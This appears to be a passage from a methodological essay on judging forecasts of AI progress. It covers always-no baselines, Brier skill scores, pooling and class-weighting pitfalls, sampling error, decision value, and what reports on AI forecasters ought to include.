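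Some questions resolved no for reasons that had little to do with what AI could do. Performance on one task did not improve, apparently because nobody had tried to improve it. In another case, a system met the technical requirements, but its makers had not submitted the result to a journal, which the question also required. The questions were also short, lasting a median of 77 days and always less than a year. The 16 numerical questions about the speed or safety of AI progress split evenly, with eight outcomes faster or less safe than predicted and eight slower or safer.

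Another 41 questions asked when something would happen. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than the crowd had predicted. Events that come later than predicted had not had time to happen, so the resolved questions make the crowd look too pessimistic about AI. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, names technological milestones among the events that cause this problem. Among 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions, only 35 had deadlines still in the future, but including them made events with the same forecast look about 1.5 percentage points more frequent than they were.

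The remedy is to set the same cut-off for every question and compare the crowd's forecasts for that date with what had happened by then. For 11 of the 41 date questions, the crowd had given at least a 25% chance that the event would already have happened. Those forecasts implied at least 5.75 events, and four happened. The crowd no longer looks too pessimistic, but 11 questions are too few to establish that it was too optimistic. Always answering no to "has it happened yet?" would have been right on 34 of the 41 questions.

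### Forecasts for 2025

In a survey that began at the end of 2024, 421 people forecast AI progress over the following year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the results. Participants came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were not a typical group.

Four of the questions were yes/no questions about whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of a risk from its models by the end of 2025. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and all three resolved yes. OpenAI dropped the fourth category, persuasion, so that question had no answer. On the other three, always no scores 1, the forecasters score 0.258 and the coin flip scores 0.25. Two of the forecasts were above 50%,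 but the 30% forecast made the forecasters' average score slightly worse than the coin flip's.

The other questions asked for numbers. Always no has no direct equivalent here, but a no-change forecast, which repeats the latest known value, is close in spirit:

| Quantity | No change | Median forecast | Result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
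| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was closer to the outcome than a forecast of no change on every row but the last. The forecasters predicted benchmarks well, but their forecasts were too low on revenue and much too high on public concern.

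### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now asks similar questions repeatedly in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Introducing LEAP* describes the panel as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

In October 2026, Todd, a panel member who had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, compared some of the panel's forecasts with events. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Most panelists expected AI to manage three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end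 of 2026, and the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd forecast a top FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, but the top score had reached 94% by September.

Some of this comparison has the problem Lehmann describes, because a forecast can prove too low at any time but too high only at its deadline. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in AI company revenue by the end of 2026 looked too high in October, but two months remained. But the bias can't explain everything. Most panelists thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025. That deadline had passed, and the figure was 5.7%.

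Todd also gives forecasters credit because most of them expected no large effects on GDP or employment by this point, and none have appeared.

### Capabilities and their effects

We can find out whether always no does better on some kinds of AI prediction than on others by counting how many of each kind came true. The median forecast is a natural threshold for the 2025 survey's numerical questions, because people set it before knowing the answer.

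| Source | Kind of prediction | Number | Came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 survey | Benchmark reaches the median forecast | 5 | 4 |
| 2025 survey | OpenAI raises a risk rating | 3 | 3 |
| AI Forecast Ledger | Capability | 2 | 1 |
| 2025 survey | Revenue or public concern reaches the median forecast | 2 | 1 |
| AI Forecast Ledger | Jobs and adoption | 3 | 0 |

Eight of the ten capability predictions came true, compared with one of the five about effects on business, work and opinion. Always no scores 0.8 on the capability predictions and 0.2 on the rest. Fifteen predictions are too few to measure the difference well. The thresholds also aren't comparable, since a survey median is roughly what informed people expect, while the Ledger's predictions are ones that attracted attention, often because they were bold.

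A prediction's category can also depend on how it is graded. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The AI Forecast Ledger grades this prediction on jobs and counts it as a miss, because the number of US radiologists grew from 30,723 to 36,024. If it were graded on how well software reads scans, it would be a prediction about capability, and the verdict might be different.

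Still, capability thresholds may resolve yes more often than questions about the job market or new laws. A capability question usually needs only one system to succeed once, and the number of systems keeps growing, whereas a change in the job market needs thousands of employers to act and a new law needs a legislature to pass it. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a LEAP respondent argues similarly that if enough AI entries try, one will eventually beat the benchmark's superforecaster score by luck.

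None of the predictions in the count are about laws. The forecasts that AI Digest collected in June 2026 offer a test, with 12 entries due to resolve by the end of December. They include a 16% chance of a US law or order on AI safety and a 58% chance that AI becomes a central issue in the midterm elections. The five entries about capabilities average 32% and the other seven average 53%, so here forecasters expected yes less often on capabilities. Question writers can reverse the pattern by setting harder capability thresholds.

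If all 12 probabilities are right, always no should score about 0.44. It will beat the coin flip only if at most two of the 12 resolve yes. Every forecast on the list, for any year, lies between 15% and 85%, so the list lacks the far-fetched questions on which always no does best.

### The mathematics of 2026

The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous math problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In November, mathematicians had a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI.

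Few forecasters had expected anything like this so soon. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem of this kind. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in August and September 2025 on the broader question of whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Connacher Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a 60% chance by 2040. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027.

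None of these forecasters said never, but they gave very little probability to 2026. Under the constant-hazard model, a 60% chance by 2040 means about 6% in the first year, and a median of 2054 means about 4% by September 2026. On a question about 2026 alone, the always-no baseline would have given almost the same answer as the researchers and the panel, and all of them would have been badly wrong.

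With the original deadline, the panel does much better. A 60% forecast for an event that happened has a squared error of 0.16, compared with 1 for always no. But adding this to a scorecard now would be misleading, because any other 2040 question on which AI makes no progress will stay open for another 14 years.

Ren and Khoja (2025) made the boldest forecasts in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, published on December 30, 2025. They gave a 70% chance that at least four of the seven Millennium Prize problems would be solved by 2040. Three are now solved, counting Navier–Stokes, Riemann and the Poincaré conjecture, which a mathematician had solved more than 20 years before the forecast. They also gave an 85% chance that by the end of 2029, AI could write a number theory paper good enough for *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals. Even optimists can underestimate a particular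 route to a milestone. In June 2026, the forecast in AI Digest's list was only 23% that Anthropic would solve a Millennium Prize problem by December.

### Extending the trend

A constant answer does not depend on the threshold or the direction of the trend. When a quantity rises steadily, trend extrapolation is a fairer simple baseline because it uses both. It also beat the average expert in Tetlock's research.

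*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a 2017 survey of AI researchers, explains why AI progress might be predictable even though individual breakthroughs are not. It notes that long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy had been very regular, and that trends in game playing and computer vision had been regular too. Many separate advances, each with an uncertain date, can add up to a smooth trend.

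Suppose that the longest task AI can complete doubles every six months and stands at one hour in January. The trend points to four hours by the end of December. Suppose also that such projections are typically off by half a doubling (more exactly, that the error is normally distributed with that standard deviation). These are the forecasts for five thresholds:

| Threshold by the end of December | Trend forecast |
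|---|---|
| 2 hours | 98% |
| 3 hours | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 2% |
| 16 hours | about 0% |

If the trend holds with that much error, these forecasts have an expected Brier score of 0.09, compared with 0.46 for always no and 0.25 for the best constant, 46%. The trend forecast scores better because it separates the easy thresholds from the hard ones. But if a question writer asks only about 8 and 16 hours, always no looks just as good, because both forecasters then predict no. If progress stops in January, always no gets a perfect score of 0, while the trend forecast scores 0.37.

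In the 2022 tournament, neither individual forecasters nor the median of their forecasts beat trend extrapolation. The institute's summary does not include separate results for trend extrapolation on the AI questions.

ForecastBench offers a more direct comparison. In LEAP's survey of February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark's superforecaster score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. According to Alexander, people who extend trend lines had long predicted 2026 or 2027. By July 2026, AI systems were statistically level with the superforecaster score. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. The trend-based prediction was closer than any of the three medians, although matching the superforecaster score is not quite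 the same as beating it.

People can also wrongly assume that an AI's current position will hold. For example, one Metaculus question was about how a bot would do in one of the site's quarterly contests. Professional forecasters saw two bots ranked 277th and 299th, expected them to stay there and gave a 0.7% chance of yes. Competing bots gave 81%, and the question resolved yes. The professionals' log loss on that question was about 5, roughly the total from answering 50% on seven questions. The bots' high forecast came from failing to find the current rankings and from optimism about AI, not from careful extrapolation.

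The main weakness of trend extrapolation is that somebody has to choose the trend. FrontierMath was only about a month old when OpenAI's o3 model raised the top score from 2% to about 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that this was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025. Forecasts made before o3 turned out about 30 points too low, and those made afterwards about 10 points too high. Todd faced a similar choice in early 2025, when it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue. It did, but Todd's forecasts often fell between the old trend and the new one.

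Straight-line forecasts also fail eventually when a quantity has a ceiling, such as 100% on a benchmark. A few participants in the 2025 survey forecast RE-Bench scores above the maximum possible. Revenue has no such ceiling, but its growth rate can change. Many participants projected that AI company revenue would double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct figure for the end of 2024, $6.4 billion, gives $19.2 billion. Revenue grew to $30.4 billion, so that forecast would have been $11.2 billion too low, while a no-change forecast would have been $24 billion too low.

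## Choosing a fair baseline

The Brier skill score measures how much of a reference forecast's error a forecaster removes:

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / reference's Brier score)

A perfect forecaster gets 100%, one who ties with the reference gets 0%, and one who does worse gets a negative score. These are the skill scores on the earlier set of 100 questions, ten of which resolved yes:

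| Forecasts | Against the coin flip | Against always no | Against the base-rate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always no | 60% | 0% | −11% |
| Base-rate answer | 64% | 10% | 0% |
| 40% on 20 questions, 2.5% on 80 | 73% | 33% | 25% |
| 70% on 20 questions, 20% on 80 | 56% | −10% | −22% |

The last forecaster removes more than half of the coin flip's error but still does worse than somebody who never read the questions.

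CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, an Australian guide for meteorologists, lists random chance, persistence (assuming nothing changes) and climatology (the long-term average) as typical reference forecasts. For questions about whether something will happen by a given date, the rough equivalents are flipping a coin, always answering no and answering with the base rate. The base rate for a question's own category and the market price are usually harder to beat.

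| Reference | What a forecaster needs to beat it |
|---|---|
| Coin flip | A rough idea of how often such questions resolve yes |
| Always no | The same, or some ability to spot the events that happen |
| Base rate | An ability to tell likelier questions from less likely ones |
| Category base rate | The same ability within a single category |
| Market price | Information that traders lack or have misjudged |

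In the newer half of Li and colleagues' Polymarket sample, about 32% of questions resolved yes, which made always no easier to beat than the coin flip. Claude Opus 4.1's skill score there is about 43% against always no, 27% against the coin flip and 15% against the base-rate answer, so a developer who wanted to impress people would use always no as the baseline.

A market price used as a baseline must be from the same time as the forecast. A price from a week later may beat the forecaster only because it reflects an extra week of news.

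### False skill from pooling

A forecaster can beat the overall base rate just by telling apart kinds of questions that have different base rates. *Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) illustrates this with two islands on an imaginary planet, where the weather is so random that nobody can do better than quote the local climate. Suppose the daily maximum temperature averages one degree above zero on one island and one degree below on the other, with a standard deviation of one degree on both. The chance of a maximum above zero is 84% on the warm island and 16% on the cold one.

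Forecasters who repeat those two numbers every day score about 0.133. Always forecasting the base rate for both islands together, 50%, scores 0.25, so the forecasters appear to have a skill of 47%. If the islands' averages are instead two degrees above and below zero, the apparent skill rises to 91%, even though the forecasters know no more about tomorrow than before.

The same thing can happen with by-date questions. Suppose half the questions in a set ask whether a war will start within a week, and 5% of them resolve yes. The other half ask about scheduled product launches, and 65% resolve yes. A forecaster who knows only which group each question belongs to answers 5% or 65% and scores (0.0475 + 0.2275) / 2 = 0.1375. Always answering the pooled base rate of 35% scores 0.2275, so the forecaster appears to have 40% skill relative to that baseline.

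Mixing groups of questions produces less apparent skill if the groups have similar base rates. An equal mix of Kalshi's weather and politics questions, which resolved yes 24% and 40% of the time, would produce an apparent skill of only 3%. Mixing time horizons can have a larger effect. Fan and colleagues' geopolitical events happened within seven days 3.9% of the time and by the last deadline 33% of the time. An equal mix of questions with those two horizons would produce an apparent skill of 14%.

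"False" is slightly harsh, because a forecaster who uses the fact that wars rarely start in a given week is more useful than one who doesn't. But a two-row lookup table could apply the same knowledge, so the 40% is no evidence that a forecaster can research a question.

Hamill and Juras suggest two main corrections. The first uses each group's own base rate as the reference forecast, which lowers the reference's score to 0.1375 and the forecaster's skill to zero. The second calculates a skill score for each group and averages them, which also gives zero here. The two corrections can give very different results for a forecaster with real skill. Someone who is perfect on the war questions and gives the base rate on the launches gets 17% with the first correction and 50% with the second. Someone who is perfect on the launches and gives the base rate on the war questions gets 83% and 50%. The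 first correction gives more weight to groups whose outcomes are more uncertain, while in the second a few odd results in a small group can distort the average.

Pooling can also raise the scores of real forecasts. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of US rain forecasts with the equitable threat score, the modern name for Gilbert's second measure of Finley's tornado forecasts. The score was about 0.415 for all locations pooled, but only about 0.28 when they grouped the locations by how often heavy rain fell and averaged the groups' scores. They recommend checking any measure by first scoring the climate forecasts and making sure they get zero.

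### Base rates before and after the outcomes

Narrower categories make a stricter baseline, but they leave fewer questions for calculating each base rate. If the rate comes from the same outcomes that the forecaster is trying to predict, the baseline has an unfair advantage. In the extreme case of one question per category, the base rate is the answer to that question.

If each question in a category has a probability b of resolving yes, a base rate scored on the same n outcomes used to calculate it has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b)(1 − 1/n). If the base rate is instead estimated from n earlier questions and scored on new ones, its expected score is b(1 − b)(1 + 1/n). With a probability of 30% and ten questions, the expected scores are 0.189 and 0.231. A forecaster who scores 0.21 therefore has a skill of −11% against the first baseline and 9% against the second.

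Li and colleagues calculated their base rate from the same outcomes they scored. This makes little difference with about 1,500 questions. If they had calculated separate base rates for finance and entertainment, which have 14 questions each, the baseline's expected score in those categories would have been about 7% too good.

A base rate taken from earlier questions can make the baseline too easy to beat, because the world may have changed since they resolved. Only 27% of Metaculus's yes/no AI questions up to 2021 resolved yes. If half of a new set do, a constant forecast of 27% gets a Brier score of 0.303, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Hamill and Juras prefer a base rate from a long independent record. Such a record often exists for weather, but there is none for AI milestones.

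A good evaluation can include both the earlier rate, which somebody could have used as a forecast, and the rate calculated afterwards. No constant forecast can score better than the later rate, so it is a check on whether a forecaster can distinguish events that happen from those that don't.

### Balancing the questions or rewording them

Some researchers try to remove the lean towards no from the test itself. The simplest way is to discard questions until half of those left resolve yes. From the set of 100, they could keep the ten that resolved yes and a random ten of the 90 that resolved no. Always answering no would then score 0.5.

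Removing most of the noes also ruins the score of the calibrated forecaster, who said 40% on 20 questions and 2.5% on 80. About 86% of the remaining 40% forecasts come true, and the forecaster scores about 0.25, the same as the coin flip. The forecasts were right for the original questions, but the forecaster lost their lead because the outcomes determined which questions counted. Choosing questions by something known beforehand avoids this. For example, a question could ask whether a benchmark score will exceed the median forecast.

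Reversing the wording of half the questions prevents a forecaster from scoring well by answering "no" to all of them, and it doesn't require discarding any questions. But a forecaster who reads just enough of each question to see which answer means "no change", and always gives that answer, can still get exactly the score that "always no" got before the rewording.

Reversal is more useful for finding out why a model gives low numbers. In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) tried it on PaLM 2, an older Google model, using 78 events from a prediction market for Google employees. The model gave the events an average probability of 25%. When they asked about the opposite of each event and subtracted the answers from 100%, the average was 40%. The two averages should be equal, but PaLM 2 gave low probabilities both to events happening and to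 the same events not happening. Its Brier score was 0.122 with the original wording and 0.181 with the reversed wording.

### Weighting yes and no equally

Pratt and colleagues also calculated separate Brier scores for the events that happened and those that did not, and averaged the two. This gives the yes questions half the total weight, however few there are:

| Forecaster | Yes questions | No questions | Ordinary Brier score | Equal weights |
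|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google employees' market | 0.259 | 0.090 | 0.133 | 0.175 |
| PaLM 2, basic prompt | 0.341 | 0.050 | 0.122 | 0.196 |
| PaLM 2, told to consider base rates | 0.455 | 0.053 | 0.156 | 0.254 |
| Coin flip | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The model beats the market on the ordinary score but loses to it when the weights are equal. Pratt and colleagues conclude that its apparent success probably came from a bias towards low probabilities, not from forecasting ability.

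The reversed questions support them, but the weighted score is poor evidence. The figures in the table imply that about 25% of the events happened. The model's average forecast was also 25%, while the market's was 33%, which was too high for this set. Equal weighting penalizes the model for a correct average, even if it was correct partly by luck. It also ranks the base-rate prompt below a coin flip, although that prompt's ordinary score beats the roughly 0.19 from always answering with the base rate.

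The underlying problem is that equal weighting is not proper. If 10% of questions resolve yes, each yes has to count nine times as much as each no. For an event with a 10% chance, a forecaster who reports p then expects a penalty proportional to

0.1 × 9 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × 1 × p² = 0.9(1 − p)² + 0.9p²

This is lowest at p = 50%. The forecaster believes 10% and gets the best expected score by saying 50%.

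Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, give the general formula. If yes outcomes have weight w, no outcomes have weight 1 − w, and the forecaster believes p, the best report is

wp / (wp + (1 − w)(1 − p))

With w = 0.9, someone who believes the probability is 2.5% should report 19%, and someone who believes it is 40% should report 86%. Caplin and colleagues trained a model to detect pneumonia in 112,120 chest X-rays, with heavy weights on the rare positive cases, and its probabilities were far too high. Applying the formula in reverse made them well calibrated.

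On the 100 questions, equal weighting reverses the order of the two forecasters:

| Forecasts | Ordinary Brier score | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 40% on 20 questions, 2.5% on 80 | 0.0675 | 0.25 |
| Base-rate answer (10%) | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Always no | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 70% on 20 questions, 20% on 80 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Coin flip | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The forecaster with the inflated probabilities now has the best score in the table.

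*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that any proper score becomes improper if its weight depends on the outcome. Scoring only the disasters that happened is the extreme case. In the paper's simulation, an "extremist" adds 2.5 to each of the best possible forecasts. Over all outcomes, the extremist's mean squared error is 6.96, compared with 0.67 for the original forecasts. On the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist's error is lower, at 1.61 compared with 2.12.

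*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) warns that even sorting forecasts by outcome can mislead. The calibrated forecaster gave an average of only 32.5% to the ten events that happened. Good calibration produces such low averages when events are hard to predict, though the figure looks like a serious underestimate.

Equal weighting has a reasonable motive. Ordinary Brier scores change with the mix of outcomes, while scores calculated separately for yes and no do not, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out. *A weighted-likelihood framework for class imbalance in Bayesian prediction models* (2025) recommends the balanced score for lopsided data. In its simulated example, training with weights improves the balanced score from 0.28 to 0.17 but worsens the ordinary score from 0.09 to 0.18. That could suit someone who only needs a yes or no and cares equally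 about both kinds of error, but not someone who needs the probabilities.

People who care more about missed events can use a proper score that penalizes misses more heavily. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) weights the probability thresholds at which people act, rather than the outcomes. For example, putting more weight on thresholds near 2% makes the difference between a 1% and a 5% forecast affect the score more.

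### Sampling error and paired comparisons

A fair baseline can still win or lose by luck. If 100 independent questions each have a 10% chance of resolving yes, always answering "no" has an expected Brier score of 0.10 with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03, so scores of 0.07 and 0.13 are both unremarkable.

The calibrated forecaster's expected lead over the always-no baseline is 0.0325. If each answered a different set of 100 questions, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 0.03, and the lead could easily disappear by chance. A paired comparison scores both on the same questions and averages the differences. If the set happens to contain many yeses, both scores get worse, and much of the effect cancels out. This reduces the standard error to about 0.0175.

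The lead is still only 1.9 standard errors, slightly below the usual threshold of 1.96. An evaluator would need about 180 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it with a one-sided test at the 5% level.

Detecting a lead over a market price takes more questions, because the lead is usually smaller. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) shows that if an event has a true probability q, the difference between the squared errors of a price m and a forecast p has a variance of 4q(1 − q)(m − p)². If a forecaster typically differs from the price by 15 percentage points on 50–50 questions, detecting a lead of 0.02 takes about 350 questions, and detecting a lead of 0.01 takes about 1,400. Many of the AI tests described earlier had fewer than 350 questions.

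Pairing can reveal a difference between two models even when the ranges for their separate scores overlap. In Li and colleagues' results, the 95% ranges for the scores of Claude Opus 4.1 (0.173 to 0.193) and Opus 4.6 (0.181 to 0.203) overlap heavily, but the paired difference of 0.009 has a range from 0.001 to 0.017, which excludes zero. Li and colleagues calculated these ranges by bootstrapping, which meant drawing questions at random from the set, with repeats allowed, recalculating the result, and doing this 10,000 times. They used only questions that both models had answered, because the missing answers were not a random selection.

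These calculations assume that the questions are independent, but questions about the same event with different deadlines are not. If the 100 questions covered 20 events with five deadlines each, and all five questions about an event always resolved the same way, the standard error for the always-no baseline would be 0.067 instead of 0.03. Bootstrapping whole events instead of single questions accounts for this.

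Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, argues for publishing the plain difference in scores instead of the skill score. Dividing by the reference's score biases the skill score in small samples. In one of Wheatcroft's examples, two forecasters of a numerical quantity are equally good, but the expected skill score is 1 − N/(N − 2) for N forecasts, or −25% for ten. If every question resolves no, as almost certainly happened in Metaculus's "AI ambiguity series", a skill score against always answering no can't be calculated, because the reference's score is zero.

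Wheatcroft also objects that a skill score of 100% is usually impossible. If nobody could have known more about those questions at the time, the calibrated forecaster's modest-sounding 25% against the base-rate answer was the best possible result. Skill scores are still convenient for comparing question sets with different base rates, so publishing them beside the differences seems better than dropping them.

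### What accuracy leaves out

Two forecasts can have nearly the same Brier score but lead to very different decisions. Suppose a council decides every night whether to grit a road. Gritting costs 1, ice on an ungritted road costs 50, and the road ices over on 5% of nights. Gritting is worthwhile if the probability of ice is above 1/50, or 2%.

A council that believes "always no" never grits, and pays 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 per night on average. One that believes the base-rate answer of 5% grits every night and pays 1. Both forecasts are right 95% of the time if anything below 50% counts as a "no". The table adds a calibrated forecaster who says 21% on a fifth of the nights and 1% on the rest:

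| Forecasts | Brier score | Average cost per night |
|---|---|---|
| Always no | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| Base-rate answer (5%) | 0.0475 | 1 |
| Coin flip | 0.25 | 1 |
| 21% on a fifth of nights, 1% on the rest | 0.041 | 0.6 |
| Perfect forecasts | 0 | 0.05 |

The coin-flip forecast of 50% has by far the worst Brier score, but it leads to less than half the loss of always answering no, because 50% and the correct 5% are both above the 2% threshold.

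If ice cost only 10, the threshold would be 10%. Always no and the base-rate answer would both lead to no gritting and an average cost of 0.5, while the coin flip would still cost 1. Briggs and Ruppert make the general point in *Assessing the Skill of Yes/No Forecasts for Markov Observations* that the best naive prediction depends on both the base rate and the loss from a mistake. For a particular decision, the fair baseline is therefore always acting or never acting, whichever costs less.

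The Brier score gives equal weight to every decision threshold between 0% and 100%, but real thresholds seem to be mostly low. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* lists estimates of 2% to 5% for orchard owners, 3% for raisin drying and 12.5% for gritting roads in winter. Forecasts of rare events can be worth a lot to these users even when the Brier skill score is low.

Average cost also leaves out the risk of a large total loss. If gritting costs 1 per night and ice forms on 1% of nights, costing 50 each time, never gritting costs 0.5 per night on average, half as much as always gritting. But over 100 nights there is a 26% chance of two or more icy ones, which would cost at least as much as gritting every night. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) finds that people who want to avoid large total losses should accept more false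 alarms than those who only want to minimize the average. For them, always answering "no" is worse than its average cost suggests.

### What to report about an AI forecaster

Evaluations often leave out the figures that readers need to calculate a baseline for themselves. A report on an AI forecaster should state:

- The number of questions, the number of separate events behind them, and the share that resolved yes, overall and by category.
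- How the evaluator chose the questions, including any filter on price or outcome, and whether every deadline had passed.
- When the system made each forecast and what it could see, especially market prices.
- The Brier scores of always no, the coin flip, the base-rate answer and, where possible, the market price, all on the same questions as the system.
- Where the base rate came from, and whether the evaluator calculated it before or after the outcomes.
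- The paired difference from each reference, with an uncertainty range that treats questions about one event as a group.
- The system's average forecast, which shows how far it leans towards no, and its calibration error and discrimination.
- How the evaluator handled missing answers and forecasts of 0% or 100%.

The individual forecasts and outcomes should also be public, so that anyone can try a different baseline or catch a mistake like the apparent mix-up over confidence in Nel's Kalshi study.
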